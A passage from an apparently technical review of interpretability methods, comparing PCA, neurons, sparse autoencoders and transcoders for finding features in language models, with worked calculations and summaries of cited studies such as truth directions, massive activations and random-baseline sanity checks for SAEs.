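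This arrangement also needs smaller weights. A network that relies on the ReLU to remove interference needs directions of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to roughly d, the number of features. In the PCA solution they add up to only m, the number of dimensions. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours linear superposition. Having very few dimensions also favours it. Prieto and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 12 features with circular correlations. Networks with fewer than six dimensions matched PCA, while those with six to ten used antipodal pairs.

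In the Wikipedia data, the names of months that are closer in the yearly cycle are more correlated. For example, January appears more often with December and February than with August. If correlation depends only on distance around the year, the leading components, apart from a constant one, are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per year, which place the months on a circle. The learned directions for the months also formed a circle. A linear readout recovered the twelve features with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were orthogonal. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) extends this explanation to word-embedding models and derives the circular geometry from symmetry in the word statistics.

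Interference also helps the network reconstruct the word "Beatles". When it is the only word in the input, its R² is near zero. In real passages the R² is above 0.5, and the surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages that contain the word. If related words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false reading, so the network uses both strategies for the same feature.

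PCA-like coding covered only a minority of the words, though. Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if its R² reached 0.5. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 required a nonlinear readout. They explain that the pairs in the earlier experiment collapsed instead of benefiting from overlap because all the principal components, including the differences, carried significant variance. A network that kept only the sums could no longer tell a from b.

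### Contrast sets

Researchers cannot change how a trained language model's features are correlated, but they can choose its inputs. A contrast set is a collection of prompts built to differ in one property and as little else as possible. For instance, every prompt might have the form "The city of … is in …", with half true and half false.

A short calculation shows when PCA will find the property. Write the activation vector for a statement as

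h = μ + τgt + r,

where μ is the average, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, t is a direction of length 1, g is the size of the effect, and r is everything else. If r is uncorrelated with truth, the covariance matrix is

C = g²ttᵀ + C_r,

where C_r is the covariance of r. If g² is much larger than the variance of r in any direction, the first principal component is close to t.

A fixed template makes r small by holding the sentence structure constant. Balancing the set makes the property common, which raises its variance. The number of features in the layer doesn't appear in the calculation, because a feature that is absent or constant throughout the set contributes no variance. PCA can therefore find a chosen property even in a layer with heavy superposition.

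In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found this pattern in LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. On carefully constructed sets of statements, the top two principal components visibly separated true statements from false ones. But the direction of separation differed between some sets, and for some statements and their negations the directions were nearly at right angles.

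Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, measured how much variance the components capture and explained the mismatch. They recorded LLaMA3-8B's residual stream at the last token of statements on six topics, including the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements. Within each topic, they subtracted the average activation vector and then averaged the true and false statements separately. When they ran PCA on these averages for affirmative statements, the first component captured about 60% of the variance. After they added negated statements, the first two components together captured more than 60%.

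These percentages make PCA look more powerful than it was, because averaging by label had already removed most of the variation unrelated to truth. After centring, each topic's true and false averages are also opposite vectors, so the averages for six affirmative topics span at most six dimensions, and the first component had to explain at least about 17% of their variance. In the unprocessed activations, the two components from the combined set explained only about 10% of the variance.

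The first two principal components closely matched two directions that Bürger and colleagues had separately learned using labels, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. The first is a general truth direction, t_G, and the second is a direction, t_P, whose sign depends on whether the statement is negated. In their model, moving from false to true shifts the activations along t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and along t_G − t_P for negated ones. These two directions are at right angles if t_G and t_P have equal length, which would account for what Marks and Tegmark saw.

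Affirmative statements alone therefore reveal only the sum t_G + t_P. This resembles the merged pairs in the toy model, except that here the choice of data causes the merging. A researcher who took the resulting component for "truth" would have a detector that fails on negated statements.

PCA also stops working when the statements become more varied. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) plotted activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along two principal components. True and false city statements began to separate around layer 8 and were almost linearly separable by layer 14. True and false claims from two open-domain collections overlapped at every layer. Linear probes trained on simpler statements could still partly distinguish the true claims from the false ones, so the activations contained relevant information that the two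 components did not capture.

This result doesn't require superposition, although Long and colleagues call it a classic case. Varied sentences make r larger, and differences in wording can then rank above truth among the principal components even if every feature has its own orthogonal direction. Gaps in the model's knowledge may also have contributed. Under a neutral prompt, it classified about 97% of the affirmative template statements correctly but only about 75% of the open-domain claims, and PCA can hardly separate statements by truth if the model hasn't learned which are true.

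### What dominates ordinary activations

Without a contrast set, the leading components can have little to do with what a text says, because in many language models a few residual-stream coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, often the first token of the sequence. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found these massive activations in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B, and in coordinates 2100 and 4743 of LLaMA2-13B, where they appeared only on the first token. So individual coordinates of the residual stream can matter, even though the architecture gives no reason to expect it.

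One such token is enough to determine the first component. Suppose the first token's activation vector is 100 times as long as each of the 1,000 vectors that follow. Its squared length is 10,000 times that of any other vector, and ten times that of all the others combined. Its direction therefore holds at least 10/11, or 91%, of the total squared length, regardless of what the other tokens represent. Subtracting the average, as PCA does, barely changes this, because the average contains only about a thousandth of the first token's vector.

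*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect using singular values, which is equivalent to doing PCA without subtracting the average. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the largest squared singular value nearly equalled both the squared length of the first token's vector and the sum of the squared lengths of all the tokens' vectors, so a single direction accounted for almost all of that sum.

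They then tested the cause in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the first layer's MLP block adds to the first token. That token's vector normally grows to about 100 times the length of the others, but after the ablation it stayed within a factor of two of their length. They also tracked an entropy measure that approaches zero as one direction comes to dominate. It normally dropped to 0.02 but stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 after the ablation, so the block's output on the first token had produced most of the dominance.

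Later work traces how the large values arise. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single coordinate of the input to a particular MLP block triggers them when its value is extreme enough. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes an earlier step. The first token has no preceding tokens to average over in attention, so its vector varies more from coordinate to coordinate. This activates a few MLP neurons that write very large values into a few coordinates, and attention heads in the next layer then concentrate on the first token.

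The network represents and uses the property "this is the first token", so PCA has found a feature here. Researchers rarely want this feature, though, and it hides the variation among the other tokens. The truth experiments avoided this problem by taking one vector per statement, near the end of the prompt. Leaving out the first token may not be enough, since Sun and colleagues found additional massive activations in LLaMA2-7B when the input contained a full stop or a line break.

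### A subspace is not a list of features

PCA can find a factor that dominates a chosen dataset, or a subspace that several correlated features share. Finding that subspace doesn't identify the features inside it, even when their directions don't overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten correlated features. The feature directions were nearly orthogonal within each set but overlapped between sets. They suggested that PCA might be safe in real networks on inputs where only one such set is active.

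PCA would still fail in this example, even though the overlaps disappear on those inputs. When one set is active, its ten feature values are independent and have equal variances, so the activations vary equally in all ten dimensions. If the sample also includes inputs on which the set is absent, the ten features become correlated, and the first component is their sum.

The truth subspace is also less complete than the cosine similarities suggest. After Bürger and colleagues removed both truth directions from the activations, a linear classifier could still separate true from false statements about cities. They suspect the model has other features that correlate with truth only within a particular topic.

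A network can arrange features sensibly without representing each one well. Prieto and colleagues selected words that their network reconstructed poorly (R² below 0.3) and found that these words still clustered by meaning. The network had placed them along directions shared with related words but preserved little information about each individual word.

A clear two-dimensional pattern can come from two features or from many. The circle of months comes from twelve word features that tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues contrasted it with a network they trained to give the compass direction from one American city to another. Its city embeddings formed a map, but no pair of cities appeared more than once in the data, so correlations could not explain the pattern. The map came from two numerical features, the coordinates of each city, which linear probes could recover. When the researchers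 kept only the subspace of those two features, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, and when they removed only that subspace, it fell to 22%.

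## Sparse dictionaries against neurons and principal components in small language models

Researchers have no list of the correct features in a trained language model, so they judge methods for finding features indirectly. They check whether anyone can describe what activates a direction, and whether editing the activations along it changes the model's output. In 2023, two groups used such tests to compare sparse dictionaries with older alternatives, one mainly with principal components and the other with neurons.

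### Sparse codes for images and words

Dictionary learning is older than research on superposition. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field wanted to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to small, oriented patterns such as edges. They treated a patch of a photograph as a sum of basis functions (fixed patterns), each scaled by a coefficient, and looked for the basis functions that best suit natural scenes.

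The components PCA found mostly spread over the whole image patch and looked nothing like the patterns the cells respond to. Noise images with the same strength as the originals at each spatial frequency, but with random phases, produce components that look identical, so PCA captured nothing about the edges.

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, trace this to PCA's use of correlations between pairs of pixels, because a line involves at least three pixels at once. They generated an image with pairwise statistics similar to those of a picture of squiggly lines, and the lines disappeared. When they matched the statistics of three-by-three blocks instead, the lines came back. PCA has the same problem with the pentagon in the toy model, because the pentagon's covariance matrix fits two features as well as five.

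They instead minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty that is lower when a few coefficients carry most of the activity. They tried three formulas for this penalty, including the absolute value of each coefficient, and got similar results. Most of the learned patterns were small and oriented, like those the cells respond to. When they built artificial images from overlapping patterns they had chosen, the method recovered those patterns. It also allows more basis functions than dimensions, although the main experiment used only 192 for patches of 256 pixels.

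Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, applied sparse coding to word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words based on the words around them. They argued that the vector for an ambiguous word like "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act, is roughly a weighted average of the vectors its senses would have as separate words, with each sense weighted by how often it occurs. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into made-up ambiguous words and trained vectors for them with GloVe, a standard embedding method. The average cosine similarity between these vectors and the predicted ones was 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000.

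One can write a vector as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, so the vector for "tie" alone is not enough to find the word's senses. Arora and colleagues looked for a single set of about 2,000 directions, which they called discourse atoms, such that every word's vector is approximately a sum of a few atoms. The same clothing atom then has to help make up the vectors for "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie", which limits the directions it can have.

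### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE looks for shared directions in a network's activation vectors. Given an activation vector h, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first line is the encoder. It produces one number per latent, and zⱼ measures how active latent j is. The second line is the decoder, which tries to rebuild h from these numbers. Column j of W_dec, written dⱼ, is the direction of latent j. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the average of

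L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ, summing over j.

The first term is the reconstruction error, which pushes the latents to account for as much of h as possible. The second is an L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the latents. Here that is just the sum of the zⱼ, because the ReLU makes each one zero or positive. Since the penalty grows with activity, the SAE uses a latent only if this reduces the reconstruction error enough, and the constant λ sets how much is enough. Every dⱼ has a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the directions, without making z any sparser.

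Minimising reconstruction error alone leads back to PCA. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that PCA minimises this error if the encoder and decoder are linear. Adding latents isn't enough to find the features. An SAE with two latents for each dimension, pointing in opposite directions along a set of perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every activation vector exactly. Any set of perpendicular axes works, so the error doesn't show where the features lie.

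The penalty breaks this tie. In the pentagon, a dictionary with four latents pointing both ways along the two coordinate axes can represent every activation vector exactly, and so can one with five latents pointing along the feature directions. When a single feature is present with value 1, the feature dictionary represents it with one latent at 1, so the penalty is λ. The axis dictionary's penalty is also λ for feature 1, but it is 1.26λ for features 2 and 5 and 1.40λ for features 3 and 4, which gives an average of 1.26λ.

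By the triangle inequality, if we write a unit vector as a sum of unit vectors with positive coefficients, the coefficients add up to at least 1. They add up to exactly 1 only if the vector is one of those unit vectors. So on inputs with a single feature present, the dictionary that reconstructs the inputs exactly with the smallest sum of coefficients is one that contains the feature directions. Minimizing reconstruction error with PCA doesn't pick out these directions, because rotating the components within the subspace they span leaves the error unchanged.

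The penalty also introduces two errors. First, if a latent points exactly along a feature with value v, minimising (v − z)² + λz gives z = v − λ/2, so the reading is always too low and features weaker than λ/2 are read as zero. The second error occurs when features 1 and 3 of the pentagon are both present. Their sum is 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, so the penalty is 2λ for the correct pair but only 0.618λ for feature 2 alone. The SAE then wrongly detects feature 2, as the threshold readout did. A variant called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the K most active latents on each input, avoids the first error but not the second.

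Olshausen and Field ran a separate optimisation for every image to find its coefficients, whereas an SAE computes them in one step. Bricken and colleagues tried some classic dictionary learning methods and chose SAEs partly because they scale to billions of activation vectors. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot. An SAE's encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features.

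### Interpretability scores in Pythia-70M

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small language models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). They used the same direction to detect each latent and to write it back, which halves the number of weights. A training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

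They tested whether latents are easier to describe than directions from other methods. To score a direction, they asked GPT-4 to describe it from five text fragments on which the direction was strongly active, showing its activation on every token. GPT-3.5 then used only the description to predict the direction's activations on ten other fragments, five on which it was strongly active and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

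The first five latents of one dictionary, which are in no particular order, had an average score of 0.31. A latent for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one described mainly as the number 5 scored 0.57. Another, described as actions performed by a subject or object, scored −0.11, which shows that some plausible descriptions have no predictive value even in a dictionary that does well overall.

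Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions from each of five methods:

- the latents of an SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions;
- the coordinates of the residual stream;
- random directions;
- principal components;
- directions from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the activations are as far from Gaussian as possible.

The latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. ICA had caught up by layer 4, the second-to-last layer, and in the final layer the latents were barely better than the baselines. SAEs may work less well in late layers, but the test may also be poorly suited to those layers, because directions there are often best described by their effect on the output, and GPT-4 saw only the inputs that activated them.

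The comparison with PCA was fairer than the one with ICA because PCA received as much data as the SAEs. ICA converges more slowly, so the researchers gave it only two gigabytes, or about four million activation vectors. With more data, it might have caught up earlier.

ICA finds no more directions than PCA, but it came second to the SAEs, and SAEs with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. Both results suggest that which directions a method finds matters more for these scores than how many there are, although a larger dictionary did reconstruct the activations more accurately. The scores therefore support looking for sparse directions rather than directions of high variance, but they are weak evidence that Pythia represents more features than it has dimensions.

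Cunningham and colleagues also compared each latent's score with simple statistics of its activations. Variance, which PCA uses to rank its components, had almost no correlation with the score (0.02). Skew, which is high for a latent that is usually off and occasionally very active, had a weak correlation (0.20).

A latent's negative bias acts as a threshold, so the latent is active on fewer inputs than a principal component, which could make it easier to describe. The researchers therefore also tested versions of PCA and ICA in which only a few directions could be active on any input, matching the average for an SAE. This closed only a small part of the gap in scores. They also scored descriptions on random fragments alone. All the scores fell, but the latents still did better than the other directions, especially in early layers.

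The residual-stream coordinates scored no better than random directions, as expected, because the architecture gives those axes no special role. For the same reason, they are a weak stand-in for neurons.

### Changing one name in a sentence

Because a direction can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it, Cunningham and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they edited the activations of Pythia-410M. They used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". A second version replaced "Bob" with "Vanessa". They aimed to make the model treat the first sentence like the second while changing as few latents as possible.

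They ran the model on the second sentence and recorded the activation of every latent at each token. They then ran it on the first sentence and replaced the residual-stream vector h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + Σ (z′ⱼ − zⱼ) dⱼ,

where zⱼ is the latent's activation on the first sentence, z′ⱼ is its activation on the second, and the sum covers only the latents selected for editing. An automated search averaged over 50 examples decided the order in which to add latents to the selection. After each addition, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's edited predictions and those for the second sentence. This is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero if they are identical. They did the same with principal components.

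At layer 11 of the model's 24 layers, the sparse dictionaries reached a given divergence with fewer edits than PCA, and the edits were smaller in total. A dictionary that differed only in being trained without the sparsity penalty (λ = 0) did not have this advantage, which is good evidence that sparsity made the difference.

PCA can need so many edits because a single change in the activations can be spread over many components. Suppose that replacing Bob with Vanessa moves the activations along one direction, at a random angle to the 1,024 principal components. Ten components chosen at random then contain, on average, about 1% of the squared length of this change. Choosing the best components first captures more of it, but many are still needed. A dictionary with one latent for each name would need two edits.

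PCA has the advantage that its 1,024 components together reproduce the activations exactly, so editing all of them must produce the second sentence's predictions. An SAE leaves some of the activation vector unexplained, and the formula for h′ keeps that part as it was in the first sentence. With sparser dictionaries, the predictions remained further from their target after all the edits.

The unexplained part also matters outside this task. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between) rose from 25 to 40. As they varied the penalty, sparsity traded off smoothly against accuracy, with no obvious best setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide the activations into sparse directions.

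### Latents and neurons in a one-layer transformer

Cunningham and colleagues had less success with MLP layers, where latents can be compared with actual neurons. Many latents were more interpretable than neurons, but many others were dead, meaning they never became active. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to score.

Bricken and colleagues studied the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. They trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on eight billion activation vectors. To reduce the number of dead latents, they periodically pointed inactive ones towards activation vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They also let a latent's encoder weights differ from its decoder direction. Latents with similar decoder directions learned encoder weights that were further apart,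 which reduced interference between them.

Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents. They excluded 168 dead latents and another 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million.

One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He scored each unit from 0 to 14 on how specific his explanation was and how well it fitted both the tokens that activated the unit and the unit's effect on the output. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not guess what it represented.

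The examples came from the full range of each unit's activations because, as in the toy models, a polysemantic neuron can look specific if one sees only its strongest activations. Jermyn divided each unit's activations into ranges and rated each range separately, 412 in all from 162 latents and neurons. Latents also fitted their explanations less well when they were weakly active, so some of them may still mix features.

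A single rater from the team that built the method is limited evidence for such a large difference, but automated tests also favored latents. The language model Claude wrote explanations of the units and used them to judge which next tokens each unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. The token is Arabic 81% of the time when the latent is active at all, and 98% of the time when it is strongly active. Ablating the latent makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and forcing it to a high value makes the model produce text in Arabic script.

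No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic as the latent does. Across the entire layer, Arabic appears only once among the 20 inputs that most activate each neuron. The neuron most correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent's direction has coefficients with an absolute value of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest by absolute value are negative. Removing this feature by deleting neurons would require deleting dozens of them, which would damage whatever else they represent.

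PCA would probably miss this feature too, because a feature this rare has little variance. Bricken and colleagues did not test this. They compared their latents with neurons rather than principal components.

The researchers chose the Arabic latent and a few others because they were easy to test. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, looked at how all of his latents relate to neurons. For 4% of them, a single neuron accounted well for the latent's direction, and for another 4%, two to ten neurons did. The other 92% were each spread over many neurons. He also found that more than half of his latents were very rarely active and had nearly the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret. If the 92% includes many of these, it overstates how many meaningful features are spread over many neurons.

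Chance in training could also produce latents that look meaningful. To check, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from different random starting weights and looked for matching latents. They found an Arabic latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic latent from the first transformer. Over the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They also trained an SAE on a transformer whose weights they had randomly shuffled. Many of this SAE's latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of most of the others. The original latents therefore reflect something the transformer learned, not only patterns in the text.

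The dictionary does not capture everything the layer does. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 21% of the increase caused by setting them all to zero. The largest dictionary reduced this to 5.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn that these figures may mislead, because each further gain may require many more latents for rare features.

### Feature splitting

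Larger dictionaries divide the same material more finely, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 latents has one for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 latents has three for base64. One responds mostly to letters in base64 strings, another to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents has many more.

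Some of the divisions reflect real differences in what the model should predict. The tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) merges two adjacent digits in a base64 string into one token, so the token after a single digit shouldn't start with a digit. Accordingly, the digit latent does much less than the letter latent to make digits likely. The researchers learned of this distinction from the SAE.

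Other divisions are harder to interpret. One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics or physics. The model might have a separate feature for "the" in each context, or it might combine one feature for "the" with another for the context. The L1 penalty is lower for the first description even if the second is correct. If "the" and physics have perpendicular directions and are both present at value 1, two separate latents add a penalty of 2λ, while a single latent for the combination has an activation of √2 and adds about 1.41λ. An SAE with spare latents can therefore reduce its loss by learning latents for combinations that the model does not represent as single features.

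Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may push too far in this direction, but they suspect that the model does represent some of the combinations. If it stored "the" and physics separately, their effects on the next-token scores would add up, raising the scores of words that often follow "the" and of words common in physics. A feature for the combination can favour the nouns that follow "the" in physics texts.

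Because latents split as a dictionary grows, their number is not a count of the network's features. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, often in groups that point in similar directions, and that a small dictionary gives a coarse summary of each group. On this view, choosing the right dictionary size isn't crucial. However, a latent in a larger dictionary can combine elements of several latents from a smaller one instead of subdividing just one. PCA's first ten components, by contrast, stay the same when one computes twenty, but this stability doesn't help if none of the ten is a feature.

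### The spread to large models

In 2023 it was unclear whether the method would work on large models. Bricken and colleagues calculated that, for an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 times as many latents as neurons would have about 20 billion parameters. They thought training such SAEs could cost more than training the model itself.

Research groups scaled up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) within a year. Peng and colleagues credit teams led by Templeton and Gao with extending SAEs to state-of-the-art language models in 2024. Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models and, by manipulating that direction, produced a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every response.

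SAEs are less convenient for tracing how a model computes something. A latent in an MLP layer usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so explaining why it activated means following all of them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) addresses this with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Researchers can then study the transcoder's latents in place of the neurons.

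This makes the connections between latents easy to calculate. Suppose that latent i, in an earlier layer, adds zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, and that latent j, in a later transcoder, reads the stream with encoder weights eⱼ. Ignoring normalisation and any attention blocks that carry the information to other tokens, latent i contributes

zᵢ (dᵢ·eⱼ)

to the input of latent j. The dot product depends only on the weights, so one can compute it once for all texts, while zᵢ shows how much the connection matters on a particular text. Dunefsky trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

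Transcoders became the basis of circuit tracing in 2025. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) cites work led by Ameisen and Lindsey that used transcoders to build attribution graphs. The nodes of such a graph are the latents active on one prompt, and the links are estimates of how much each latent contributes to others and to the output. Lindsey and colleagues used the method to examine which concepts a model represents when it adds numbers or has just finished the first line of a poem.

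Some of these studies use cross-layer transcoders, which read the input of one MLP block and help predict the outputs of that block and later ones. Simpler transcoders that cover a single block also work for tracing circuits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses single-block transcoders with 163,840 latents each.

Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a shift from neurons to learned sparse dictionaries as the basic units of analysis. They attribute it largely to automated interpretability scores, which Cunningham and colleagues had also used as evidence. Later comparisons with random and supervised baselines raised doubts about how strong this evidence is, but by then sparse autoencoders and transcoders had become the usual starting point.

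Sparse dictionaries replaced the older methods only as the default tool for finding unknown features. Researchers still use PCA to look for a property they have chosen in advance, for instance on a contrast set of true and false statements. Pruning remains a standard way to shrink networks and reduce the compute they need. SAEs can't replace it because they add parameters and leave the original network at its full size.

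## Do sparse autoencoders find the features? Random and supervised baselines

In the 2023 tests, latents were easier to describe than principal components, and researchers could change a model's output with fewer edits along latents than along components. But a method can beat PCA without finding the network's features. Later work compared SAEs with stronger baselines: supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, and autoencoders whose weights partly stay at their random starting values.

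### Separating the attributes of a city

In *RAVEL*, Huang and colleagues tested whether a method could find the part of an activation vector that holds one attribute of an entity, such as the continent of a city. They ran Llama2-7B on a prompt about Paris and another about Tokyo, then replaced the "continent" part of the residual-stream vector for Paris with the same part of the vector for Tokyo. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Asia but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages how often the targeted attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

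The entities were cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The table gives scores on entities held out from training.

| Method | Learns from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole vector | Nothing | 40.5% |
| PCA | Activations | 39.5% |
| SAE with 16,384 latents | Activations | 48.6% |
| Linear probe | Attribute labels | 48.8% |
| Selected coordinates | Results of edits | 52.2% |
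| Learned subspace | Results of edits | 56.5% |
| Learned subspace, also trained to preserve other attributes | Results of edits | 60.1% |

A classifier trained on attribute labels chose the relevant PCA components and SAE latents. The SAE beat PCA, which did no better than replacing the whole vector. However, the SAE scored slightly lower than an edit that changed nothing, which would score about 50% because it would always preserve the other attributes but never change the targeted one.

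Selecting individual coordinates of the residual stream worked better than the SAE, although the architecture gives those coordinates no special role. Huang and colleagues trained the selection on the same kind of edit that the test measures, which gave it an advantage. Good supervision can evidently make up for a poor choice of directions. Even the best method could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, so the model itself may entangle these attributes.

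### Reconstruction without recovery

We can't tell from the RAVEL scores whether the SAE's latents were features, because nobody knows Llama2-7B's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore began with artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and summed about 20 of them, with strengths close to 1, to make each activation vector. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 of them active at a time, so each SAE could have matched every feature with its own latent.

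When all features were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. In one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to its strict limit on the number of active latents.

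They then made some features much more common than others, as in real text. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7–9%, mostly those that occur most often. With the frequencies they used, the most common 9% of features produce roughly 59% of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct the activations fairly well while missing nearly all the other features. PCA also misses rare features because they contribute little to the variance.

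An SAE can reconstruct its inputs better while recovering fewer features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained TopK SAEs on a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. With four active latents, the SAE matched all the features. With 13, the reconstruction error fell to about one thirty-fourth of that level, but the SAE matched only 11% of the features. An average input contained about one of these features, so even four active latents were more than enough.

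### Dictionaries that stay close to random

For their main experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used real activations from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, which has 2,304 dimensions. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens, together with three handicapped versions:

- a frozen decoder, in which every latent keeps its random starting direction and only the encoder and biases learn;
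- a soft-frozen decoder, in which a direction can move only as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or more;
- a frozen encoder, in which the encoder weights stay random and the SAE learns only the latents' thresholds and directions.

If the usual scores measured whether an SAE had found the features, the fully trained version should score much higher than the others. The table shows results for one common design, BatchTopK, with an average of 160 active latents. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that detects a concept from a single latent, where guessing gives 0.5.

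| Version | Variance explained | Probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also measured interpretability much as Cunningham and colleagues had, but scored each description by how accurately it predicted which of 100 passages activated the latent. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

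Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the handicapped versions match fully trained SAEs, but no single version does so on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder does about as well on interpretability and RAVEL, while the frozen decoder comes closest on probing. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds, at another layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B. Full training usually helped, though often not by much. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

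Some of the RAVEL comparisons are uninformative. Outside layer 12 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, close to the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get.

The soft-frozen constraint is also weaker than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has 36% of its squared length in other directions, which training can choose freely. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that any of the 73,728 latents can turn far enough to point directly at a given feature. But a latent that can't do so can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves training about 10% of the squared length, the RAVEL score was still 0.68. Freezing the directions completely lowered it to about 0.55, so this small learned part matters a good deal.

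The interpretability score has a different weakness. It depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen version trains its encoder without restriction, so its score of 0.88 shows that a latent's activity can be easy to describe even if its direction is mostly random. The frozen encoder is a better control for this score, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

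These results weaken the inference from the 2023 comparisons that the latents' directions are features, because high interpretability scores cannot establish that. The random directions that Cunningham and colleagues tested had no trained encoder to determine when each one should be active, so a frozen-decoder SAE would have been a stronger baseline.

The evidence for individual latents can be stronger. For example, Bricken and colleagues also tested the Arabic latent by ablation. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method, and they did not test transcoders.

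Longer training might move the directions further. In one of their runs, the SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of training and 86% at the end, and most directions had barely moved. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can look finished even though dictionaries from different seeds are hardly more alike than random ones.

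### When the concept is known in advance

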